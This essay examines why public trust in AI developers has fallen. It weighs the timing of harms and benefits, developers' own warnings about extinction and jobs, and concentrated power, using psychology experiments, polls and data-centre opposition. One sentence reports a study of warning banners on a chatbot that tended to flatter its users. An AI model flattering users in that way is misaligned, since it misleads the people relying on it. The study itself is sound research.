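Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the asymmetry with 396 people in Britain, using the case of genetically modified food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones. Much of this difference arose because people interpreted events in line with their existing views, and most already opposed genetically modified food. But bad events also had more effect among people with no strong view.

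The best case for a lasting effect combines these findings. Most people presumably had no firm opinion of AI developers before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If they first noticed cheating and job losses, the bad news would have counted heavily because they were undecided, and the resulting distrust would have affected how they judged later news. However, nobody in these surveys went through that whole process. Cvetkovich and colleagues compared people who already trusted an industry with people who already distrusted it, and the distrust could have had any cause.

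Slovic's critics also doubt that all trust is fragile. The review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* describes their distinction between confidence, which rests on a record of performance, and social trust, which rests on shared values. A single failure can break confidence, but social trust is more resilient. If they are right, a customer who likes Anthropic only because Claude works well may leave after one bad release, while someone who thinks the company shares their values may forgive it. The same resilience could work against a developer, since someone who thinks OpenAI's values are wrong may not change their mind when it helps to cure a disease.

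### When harms make benefits look smaller

People's feelings about a technology may also connect their judgments of its risks and benefits. Riskier technologies often have greater benefits, since people tend to ban or abandon those that are risky and useless. Yet people tend to judge a technology as less beneficial when they see it as riskier. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people derive both judgments from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

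In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Some had only about five seconds per rating, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, averaged across the items, was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect inverse one.

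The second experiment is more relevant to AI's early harms. The researchers gave 213 American students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text mentioned no benefits. Texts about high risks raised the risk ratings and lowered the benefit ratings.

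The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of all trials. In those trials, the rating that the text did not mention moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and confirmed the general pattern, except that reading about low benefits didn't make people think the risks were higher. The original experiment hadn't found this effect for nuclear power or food preservatives either. So the lack of a cancer cure probably doesn't make AI seem more dangerous, but early harms could make people think less of its benefits, including those they already have. For example, a parent who is angry about cheating may give a chatbot less credit for good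 tutoring.

Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect, since people could reach the same judgments by reasoning. Both teams collected ratings right after people read a paragraph. For the order to matter in 2035, the bad feeling from early harms would have to last through ten years of other experiences with AI. The affect heuristic could just as easily help developers, because a benefit people experience themselves might make the remaining risks look smaller.

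According to a review of his book on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Juma also drew on loss aversion, which is people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. AI's early harms often take away something that people had or were counting on, such as a quiet street or a first job. If losses count double, AI's benefits would have to be twice as large as its harms before people felt even. That would be true whichever came first, so loss aversion gives the harms more weight but doesn't make their timing important.

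### Decisions that outlast the mood

Politics can make a temporary loss of trust permanent, even if people reason without bias. The observer whose trust has fallen to 20% may recover it in ten years, but if there is a vote on a data centre this year, they will vote with their trust still at 20%. Sun said in June that unions, social conservatives and environmentalists were joining forces on measures such as data-centre moratoria. She also expected AI to feature heavily in the 2028 presidential campaign, because politicians had noticed how much voters feared it.

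Laws can last long after the fears behind them have faded. If they also slow AI research, the benefits will arrive later, and doubters will be able to say for longer that the benefits haven't come. One local moratorium would hardly slow research, since a company could build elsewhere, but many moratoriums might.

Juma's book uses margarine to show how far such laws can go. The American dairy industry persuaded five states to require manufacturers to dye margarine pink. But margarine was cheaper than butter from the start, so the public didn't have to wait for a benefit, and the campaign came from a threatened industry rather than from an impatient public. The example shows that opponents can get their fears written into law, but it is poor evidence that the order of harms and benefits led them to do so.

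Early political decisions could also help developers. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents thought labelling, public consultation and making companies liable for damage were especially important for keeping trust in how the government regulated genetically modified crops. If voters get similar rules for AI while angry about the early harms, they may trust developers more by the time the benefits arrive.

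### Why people often choose the bad part first

One objection is that people often like to get the bad part over with. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 48 museum visitors in Chicago to plan two weekends, one with an irritating aunt who cooks terribly and the other with former colleagues they liked. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first.

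Loewenstein and Prelec explain such choices partly by loss aversion. People get used to what they have, so they experience an improving sequence as a series of gains and a worsening one as a series of losses. Harms now and cures later is an improving sequence, so by this reasoning the public should prefer it to cures now and harms later.

The answer depends partly on whether the two events feel connected. When Loewenstein and Prelec put 26 weeks between the weekends, the share who wanted to visit the aunt first fell to 52%. On Amodei's aggressive timeline, the full list of cures would arrive more than eight years after ChatGPT's launch at the earliest. Few people who lose a job this year will connect that loss with cures that come years later.

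The preference for improvement also depends on how researchers ask about it. In *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) told 181 students about a medical study that paid $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year, and asked what a rival study would have to pay in a year if it paid only $1,000 now. Students who liked improvement for its own sake should have accepted less than $2,000, but only four did, and the average answer was $2,711. In another of their surveys, 81% of people who had to eat a cup of ketchup chose to do it that day rather than later. But in a separate group that named a price for each date, only 14% would do it for less money that day.

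Doubt about the later benefit weakens the preference further. The museum visitors could assume that their friends would be there the following weekend, and Frederick and Loewenstein list uncertainty about later outcomes as a reason to want the good part first. Suppose that AI's early harms lower someone's wellbeing by 10 points and that a later cure would raise it by 30. If the cure is certain, they gain 20 points overall. At the 34% chance from the earlier example, the cure's expected benefit is about 10 points, so they roughly break even. At 20%, the expected benefit is 6 points, leaving an expected loss of 4.

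The benefit may also go to somebody else. In these experiments the same person met the aunt and the friends, but a graduate who can't find a first job may get only the bad part of the sequence. They may never get the disease that AI helps to cure, or may not be able to afford the drug. If the graduate believes there is a 34% chance of the cure and a 50% chance of benefiting from it personally, the cure is worth about 5 points in advance, against a loss of 10. The graduate might still accept this for the sake of the patients, but developers can't count on that generosity.

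The objection holds for people who already trust developers. Someone who is 90% sure of the cure, and sure of having access to it, values it at 27 points and can accept the early harms for its sake, much as a patient accepts a painful operation from a good surgeon. Someone who is only 20% sure of the cure sees the same order of events as a swindle. The order probably does most damage among people who already doubted developers, and those doubts need a separate explanation.

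## The view that developers' own warnings caused the distrust

AI developers may have created some of those doubts themselves. On this view, executives spent years telling people that AI could take their jobs or kill them, and people believed it. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* supports this view by quoting executives. In 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". The first remark may have been a joke, but executives can hardly be surprised if people believed them.

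If this explanation is right, people could distrust developers without having been harmed by AI. Developers could also regain some trust by changing how they talk about AI, long before it helps produce any medical cure.

### What Baker and Lehane object to

Kahn reported that Gavin Baker, chief investment officer at Atreides Management, blames Amodei's warnings for the hostility and worries that it is making business harder for AI companies and could end the United States' lead in the technology. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Baker wants Amodei to talk more about gains such as medical advances while staying open to regulation if it proves necessary.

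Baker also gave an accidental example of how warnings might damage trust. On the podcast he repeated a rumour that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. In the post that Amodei replied to, Baker accepted the correction but wrote that many people found the rumour believable because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". Someone who has often heard a chief executive call AI immensely powerful and dangerous may find it easier to believe that he wants to control it. But Baker was describing people in Silicon Valley, who follow Amodei much more closely than most voters do.

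By October, Senator Bernie Moreno had taken up the complaint, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and calling his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*).

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, criticised alarming rhetoric in April, after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Investigators found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. Lehane said that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He also mocked the opposite prediction, that everyone will live by the beach and paint watercolours, and complained that extreme predictions hadn't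 come true. He wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

Lehane had some support outside the industry. Tech Policy Press argued that fear of the end times can push people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and cited the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. But one attacker is little evidence of what the public trusts, and fear of extinction isn't the only motive for violence. Angelo also describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre. The attacker left a note that read "no data centers".

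Lehane is an awkward messenger because he works for Altman, who had issued some of the starkest warnings. Gizmodo made this point, noting that the executives now telling everyone to calm down had earlier told Congress how frightening AI was.

### Airlines and the word "safe"

Gioino compares AI with air travel. The historian Richard Popp says that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the disaster finally convinced airlines to stop using the word "safe".

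Gioino thinks Amodei is repeating the mistake, because a company that keeps calling itself the safe one implies the whole industry is dangerous. Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he first took it for satire.

The Lockerbie example supports a different lesson. Pan Am's campaign failed because it told passengers they were safe and then a bomb killed people on one of its flights, whereas Amodei's critics accuse him of not reassuring people enough. An AI company that advertised cures and then didn't produce them would be closer to Pan Am's position.

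Airlines still talk about danger, but they moved the subject from their advertisements to the safety briefing that the law requires on every flight. AI companies publish safety reports with many new models, but few customers read them, so most people hear about the risks from interviews and headlines.

### The warnings, by date

Developers and their former employees have been issuing warnings for years:

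| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, leaves Google and warns about the technology. |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others sign a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, leave the company. |
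| May 2025 | Amodei warns that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's risks. |
| February 2026 | The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic. |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%. |
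| 13 September 2026 | Amodei says that the industry lied about the risks "for too long" and calls for a slowdown. |

The timing doesn't fit Baker's explanation well. Fortune (2026) points out that when Hinton left Google, data centres weren't yet a political issue and there was no public backlash. Coxon's warning, by contrast, got 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, although he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and much better-known people had said similar things for years. The warning may have spread because the public was already angry. Axios also reported that the backlash had until then centred on tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. Baker complained in August, so the September warnings can't have caused the hostility he meant.

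The lack of a backlash in 2023 doesn't prove that the early warnings had no effect, because people can lose trust in a company years before they join a campaign against it. Job losses are also a tangible harm that executives themselves predicted. Platformer describes the fear of losing work as a primary reason for opposition to data centres, but also wrote that there was no AI jobs crisis at the time. If many people fear losses that mostly haven't happened, they could have got the idea from Amodei, from employers who blamed layoffs on AI, or from watching a chatbot do part of their job.

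A warning can also become exaggerated as people repeat it. Amodei's forecast concerned entry-level white-collar jobs, but Ma summarised it as a prediction that AI could wipe out 50% of all white-collar jobs. Amodei complains that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that his messaging has been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits".

In May 2026 Amodei softened the forecast. At an event with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). Ma notes that Altman changed his message in a similar way while both companies were preparing to go public. People who noticed could lose trust in the developers, concluding either that the earlier warnings were exaggerated or that the new optimism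 was meant for investors.

### Warnings as a strategy

Other critics think the warnings serve the companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI firms with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention away from present harms by talking about a future catastrophe. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause on new language models, but none of the executives who signed paused their own work. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

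This sequence could have resulted from a deliberate strategy, but it could also have happened because executives were sincerely worried and politicians had their own reasons to weaken the law. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that companies noticed the message worked than that they had a secret plan.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a milder version of the charge, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the charge largely unsupported, because attention to present harms hadn't fallen as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases had risen. It is hard to rule out, though, that attention would have risen even more without the talk of extinction.

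The warnings might also help companies sell AI. A forecast that AI will replace half of junior office staff frightens graduates, but investors can also read it as an estimate of how much work the product might do. Altman called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing" in April, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic supported a California law, SB 53, that exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The exemption protects small start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals.

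In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) asks why executives who fear a catastrophe don't shut their companies down. If a fertiliser maker found that its product could kill millions of people, he writes, it should warn customers and also stop making it. AI executives can reply that their rivals would carry on without them, but the fertiliser maker could say the same.

These critics disagree with Gavin Baker about whether warnings help or hurt the industry. Both sides could be partly right, since a warning might impress investors and lawmakers while putting off everyone else. People who suspect an executive's motives might also trust the company less, even if the warnings don't frighten them.

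Critics of the warnings can have motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the attacks on people who spoke up after Coxon resigned. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI's risks. A message's funding is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it false.

### The case for warning people anyway

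Amodei's main reply is that warnings tell people little they don't already sense. He told Baker that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. This is plausible for jobs and cheating, which people can see for themselves, but much less plausible for extinction, which few people would infer from using a chatbot to write emails.

He also argues that honesty damages trust no more than ignoring the risks does, and may damage it less. Suppose a warning immediately lowers trust in a company by 5 points, while silence lowers it by 20 points, but only if the harm happens and people learn that the company knew. Silence is then the worse choice if the chance of being found out is above 25%. Developers could be fairly sure that students would cheat, so they had little to gain by hiding it. At the 10% chance that Hubinger gave for extinction, silence would lower trust by only 2 points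 on average, and even that overstates the loss, because nobody would be left to blame the company. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore warn people about cheating and keep quiet about extinction.

So the case for warning people about extinction has to rest on Amodei's other argument, that honesty is right "on the merits". If a company believes that its product might kill people, those people deserve to know, regardless of the effect on the share price. The company's duty is to tell them what its executives believe, including how uncertain they are. That duty doesn't excuse forecasts more dramatic than the evidence supports, so Lehane's complaint about extreme predictions can be fair even if Baker's call for more positive messaging is bad advice.

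### What experiments have measured

The best test would randomly assign people to read a developer's warning or promise and then measure their trust in AI companies, but nobody appears to have published one. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest. It describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

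The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Warnings can therefore modestly change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes. Years of repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them.

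The results count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts ordinary people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who saw these headlines rated how much immediate harms would matter 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline result. The larger third study found no significant change. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But Kayser-Bril's charge is mainly about politicians, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how such talk affects regulators' priorities or research funding.

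Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI and support for regulating it, but not trust in AI companies. They varied the subject of the headlines but not who gave the warning. If people react to a chief executive's apparent hypocrisy, as Dean Baker does, their experiment would not detect it.

Other experiments measure trust in AI systems. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A banner disclosing this tendency lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The average person who saw this banner would rank at about the 43rd to 46th percentile of trust among those who didn't. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI made no significant difference. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) and *A light-touch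 AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also randomly assign people to see warnings, but they measure trust in AI's health information and in AI generally.

Researchers could measure trust in the companies with existing survey questions. A survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how much they trust AI companies, whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust an AI's creators to control every version of it. Researchers could ask the same questions after giving people Amodei's jobs forecast, his promise to defeat cancer or an unrelated text. The jobs forecast might well make people more confident that Anthropic cares about safety but less confident that it can control what it builds.

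## The view that power and unequal gains caused the distrust

On this view, people distrust AI developers because a few companies make the decisions, a few owners collect the gains, and everyone else bears the harms. Softer messaging would do little to reassure people who object to who owns and controls AI. Quicker benefits wouldn't help much either if they went to the same few people.

Calestous Juma thought power and unequal gains mattered as much as timing. In his article for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that resistance to a technology grows when people expect the benefits to go to a small section of society and the risks to spread widely. He thought this was why technologies promoted by large corporations often meet stiff opposition. In The Conversation, he traced much of the opposition to genetically modified crops in Africa to a deep feeling of exclusion. According to the Belfer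 Center's summary of his book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, very unequal societies are likely to have fiercer arguments about technology.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, applied similar reasoning to hostility toward AI in 2026. One cause he gave was the companies' own warnings, which he thinks they issued partly to impress investors, but most of the others concern power. Employers require staff to use AI, Google built it into search without a way to opt out, and people associate it with a few very rich owners at a time when most Americans want the government to reduce inequality.

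The search example separates power from timing rather well. AI summaries are immediately useful to someone who likes them, as Kahn did on his family holiday. Someone who preferred the old list of links got the same feature at the same time and had no choice about it, so delay can't explain their annoyance.

Krugman also points to a 1999 survey in which Americans, especially internet users, were extremely positive about computers and technology. The early internet made some founders and investors very rich too, so concentrated wealth evidently isn't enough to turn the public against a technology. One difference may be that most people in 1999 could still choose whether to go online.

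### Cancer as a justification

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to how companies use the promise of curing cancer. It accepts that AI can help cancer research but disputes that a cure requires unrestrained growth by the largest AI companies. It cites Google's recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in which Google opens with AI's potential to revolutionise healthcare and then asks the federal government to override state AI laws and free up energy for data centres. Anthropic used Amodei's cancer forecast in its submission to argue for more energy infrastructure and faster government use of AI.

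On this view, a distant benefit for patients is used to argue for giving companies what they want now. AI Now doubts that everyone would get a cure even if one came, because drug companies used patents and secrecy laws to keep Covid-19 vaccines from poorer countries.

Developers have a reasonable reply to part of this. Amodei's forecast depends on powerful AI, and if building it takes far more computing power, the data centres are a step towards the cure. AI Now answers that the AI tools that had helped patients and researchers most were not chatbots or large language models. That was a fair description of the record when it wrote, but it doesn't show what future cures will need. The vaccine example supports the complaint about unequal shares better than any complaint about speed, since many people did get a vaccine quickly.

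### The AI populists

Jasmine Sun (2026), in *my week with the AI populists*, described the people in Washington who are trying to turn such complaints into a political movement. In her summary, one side had all the money and the other had all the people. The movement includes social conservatives who worry that chatbots will replace human relationships, progressives who think technology companies are reckless, and some campaigners who fear human extinction. Many of them feel that social media companies fooled them and are determined not to be fooled again.

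They don't fully trust one another either. One conservative wondered whether the extinction campaigners really cared about children or had taken up the issue because their warnings about extinction weren't working. Sun disagrees with the populists on many issues and opposes blanket bans on data centres or chatbots, which makes her account of their strength more credible. Still, a week of meetings in Washington is better evidence of what activists and officials think than of what most voters think.

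No topic came up more often in those meetings than data centres.

### What the neighbours bear and what they get

A data centre concentrates the burdens of AI in one place. One complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is about two miles long, based on a drive-past time reported by the newsletter Gradient Flow. Neighbours hear humming, buzzing and occasional rattling. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has roughly one data centre for every two square miles, Sun visited a 300-year-old cemetery with data centres on three sides. She paraphrased one person's complaint as "All this mess—just to help my kids cheat?"

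That complaint fits the claim that people distrust developers because AI's risks arrived before its benefits at least as well as it fits the argument about power. The speaker has seen an ugly building and a bad use of chatbots but no large benefit yet, and doesn't say that someone else got the benefit.

Some people who live near data centres do benefit from them. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was due to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people. That is about $700 per resident, which could pay for much better schools or lower taxes. A data centre project may also employ about 500 well-paid construction workers for two to six years, though it needs far fewer people once it is running. However, in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026) describes meeting more than 300 Americans from 29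 states to ask about foreign policy, and many wanted to talk about AI instead. They described data centres as a drain on their towns, with generous incentives for the company, higher bills and few permanent jobs.

The people who receive the tax money may not be those who pay the higher bills. Suppose a new data centre needs $300 million of grid improvements and the local utility serves 500,000 households. If the utility passes on the whole cost, each household pays $600, or $30 a year over 20 years before interest. Households in the next town pay it too, but their council collects no property tax from the data centre. If regulators make the developer pay, households pay nothing. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), raised this issue when she said that the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility".

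So the complaint about electricity has a sound basis, although the size of the problem depends on the place and on how regulators divide the cost. Sun thought people had dramatically overstated the water problem, and she called the energy story "fuzzier". Gradient Flow explains that many newer data centres recycle their cooling water, and that some use less than nearby golf courses. Even with recycling, they still consume some water, and a large campus can strain a dry area. Independence County in Arkansas cited limits on its water supply when it banned new data centres until 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A resident concerned about water, noise or tax breaks should therefore ask about the particular site.

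Correcting the claims about AI's water use would probably change few minds. According to Gradient Flow, people often use an environmental objection to express a deeper one about trust, fairness or consent. That may be true, but the theory is convenient because it lets an observer read almost any complaint as one about power.

### Secrecy and old promises

Companies' negotiations with local officials give better evidence that power matters. Officials have signed nondisclosure agreements that stopped them from naming the developer, the customer or the expected electricity demand. Contractors and workers leaked the details, so residents heard rumours while their council stayed silent. Gradient Flow acknowledges that companies may have used these agreements out of habit. Residents still had good reason to feel that other people had decided before telling them.

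Some residents did get to object, but lost. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and that construction began weeks later. Gradient Flow describes a small township, possibly the same one, that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting. Gradient Flow argues that even if the settlement paid for schools, people learned from it that a rich enough company can overrule a vote. It adds that a bigger offer can make residents more suspicious, because it looks like an attempt to buy their consent.

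People in Wisconsin also remember Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, which won substantial public support for a factory there by promising 13,000 jobs and created about 1,000. Microsoft and OpenAI had nothing to do with that promise, but residents who helped pay for the factory can reasonably be skeptical of the next company's promises. Foxconn is an odd example of unequal gains, though, because the public paid first and most of the benefit never came. That is closer to Sun's point about developers losing credibility while people wait for the cures.

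### How large the opposition is

Most Americans don't want a data centre nearby. In a May 2026 Gallup survey that Platformer cited, 71% opposed one in their area, and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it. Gradient Flow takes the high figure as a sign that the opposition goes beyond ordinary objections to local building, since most of these people have no project near them. But respondents had to imagine one nearby, so their answers may still be about noise and bills.

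Two groups count the data center projects that opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, includes delays as well as cancellations. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for early 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the following quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) explains that Relae, a climate company, counts only cancellations that followed community opposition.

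| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2025 | Relae | Cancelled | 7 | |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

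The number of blocked or delayed data center projects fell in the second quarter, but the 16 cancellations in the third were still more than double the number a year earlier. According to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), local governments stopped 11 of the 16, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) quotes counts of two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. By mid-2026, Data Center Watch had found 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

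Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes the delays to power limits and shortages of grid equipment as well as to opponents. Construction was still at a record level in the first half of 2026 despite the opposition, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, wrote that they were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. The votes were mostly held in places where somebody already cared enough to force one, so the result overstates support for limits in the country as a whole. In September, Data Center Watch also found little evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins elections.

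The details of the measures are more useful for judging the argument about power. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 that passed. Seventeen banned some or all data centres. Two, including one in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave voters a say over individual projects. Only one, in Perry, Ohio, dealt with money. It requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

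Janesville comes closest to a clear example of people wanting a say in a development as well as a share of its benefits. General Motors had closed its plant there and left contamination that would cost an estimated $30 million to clean up. A data centre developer offered to pay for the clean-up, a visible local benefit that nobody else was offering. Voters still decided that any development on the site costing more than $450 million would need their approval.

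The bans are harder to interpret, because some people might vote for one to get a better deal and others because they wouldn't accept a data centre on any terms. Neither earlier benefits nor a fairer share would win over the second group.

### Distrust before ChatGPT

Americans had begun to lose faith in technology companies well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2015, 71% told the Pew Research Center that these companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% said the effect was negative. By 2019 the figures were 50% and 33%, with similar shifts among Democrats and Republicans. Brookings describes a separate survey that tracked the same people over time. Their confidence in technology companies fell more between 2018 and 2021 than their confidence in any other type of institution.

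Gallup measured public confidence in "large technology companies" both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The share of people with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence was 32% in 2020 and 29% in 2021, according to MarketingCharts' *Fewer Than 1 in 3 Adults Have A Lot of Confidence* (2021). The Saline Journal reported a share of 26% for 2022, and The Washington Times (2023) reported the same share for 2023. By June 2026 it had fallen to 20%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

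Confidence in technology companies fell by six points in the two years before ChatGPT and by another six in the four years after the 2022 survey. AI can't have caused the first fall. But something new may have happened recently, because the share of people with very little or no confidence jumped from 32% to 41% in the year to June 2026. A general dislike of business doesn't explain the later fall. Confidence in big business was 14% in 2022 and 17% in Gallup (2026), so it held steady or rose slightly over the same period.

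An early fall in trust doesn't prove that power and unequal gains caused it. Some direct evidence about power comes from surveys reported in the Benton Institute's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, in which 72% of Americans already thought social media companies had too much political influence in 2020, and 78% did in 2024. But people seem to mind that power more when it benefits their political opponents. Republicans' confidence in large technology companies fell from 35% to 17% between 2020 and 2021, according to TheBlaze's *Gallup poll shows decline in Republicans' confidence in Big Tech, big business*. Major platforms had removed Donald Trump in January 2021. Morning Consult (2025) found that Republicans' trust in Silicon Valley later recovered by 12 points, to 39%, while Democrats' trust fell from 51% in 2023 to 43%. The companies changed their political allies in those years,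 but they didn't become less powerful or share their profits more widely.

Social media is also a problem for the ordering claim. Its benefits came early and were clear to most people, who could find old friends and share photographs for free. The harms became obvious later. Technology companies then lost much of the public's trust, which they should have kept if early benefits were enough. Krugman blames this loss on both the damage that social media did and "enshittification", a popular term for companies making a product worse once people depend on it. Yet in 2015 a handful of owners already controlled these companies and kept most of the profits, and 71% of Americans approved of the companies. Early benefits seem to have won trust for some years even though users had no share of the profits and no say in how the companies were run.

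### Where the two explanations part

The ordering claim implies that early, visible benefits would be enough to prevent or repair much of the distrust. If power and unequal gains are the cause, people also need a share of those benefits and a say in the decisions. The two explanations predict different levels of trust in only two of four cases:

| | Most people get a share and a say | A few keep the gains and make the decisions |
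|---|---|---|
| **Large benefits come early** | Both predict high trust | Ordering predicts high trust, power predicts low trust |
| **Large benefits come late** | Ordering predicts low trust for now, power predicts that trust can hold | Both predict low trust |

AI is mostly in the bottom right of this table today, because the cures haven't come and a few companies make the main decisions. We would expect low trust under either explanation, so we can't use low trust alone to decide which is right. Free chatbots seem to belong in the top right, because they are useful now, hundreds of millions of people have them, and a few companies control them. A defender of the ordering claim can reply that developers promised much larger benefits than help with an email.

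That defender can argue more persuasively that delay and unequal shares usually come together. Americans saw Motorola's first mobile phone, for example, as a toy for the rich. For someone who couldn't afford one, "the benefits haven't arrived" and "the benefits go to the rich" described the same situation. Phones later became cheap enough for Kenyans to use them to send money, which ended both complaints at once. A new cancer drug could likewise be expensive at first and cheaper after its patent expires.

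The claim that AI's risks arrive before its benefits is also about benefits that reach most people. A cure that only billionaires could buy wouldn't count as an early benefit under either explanation, because most people would still be waiting for it. Much of the apparent disagreement about how the gains are shared is therefore about words.

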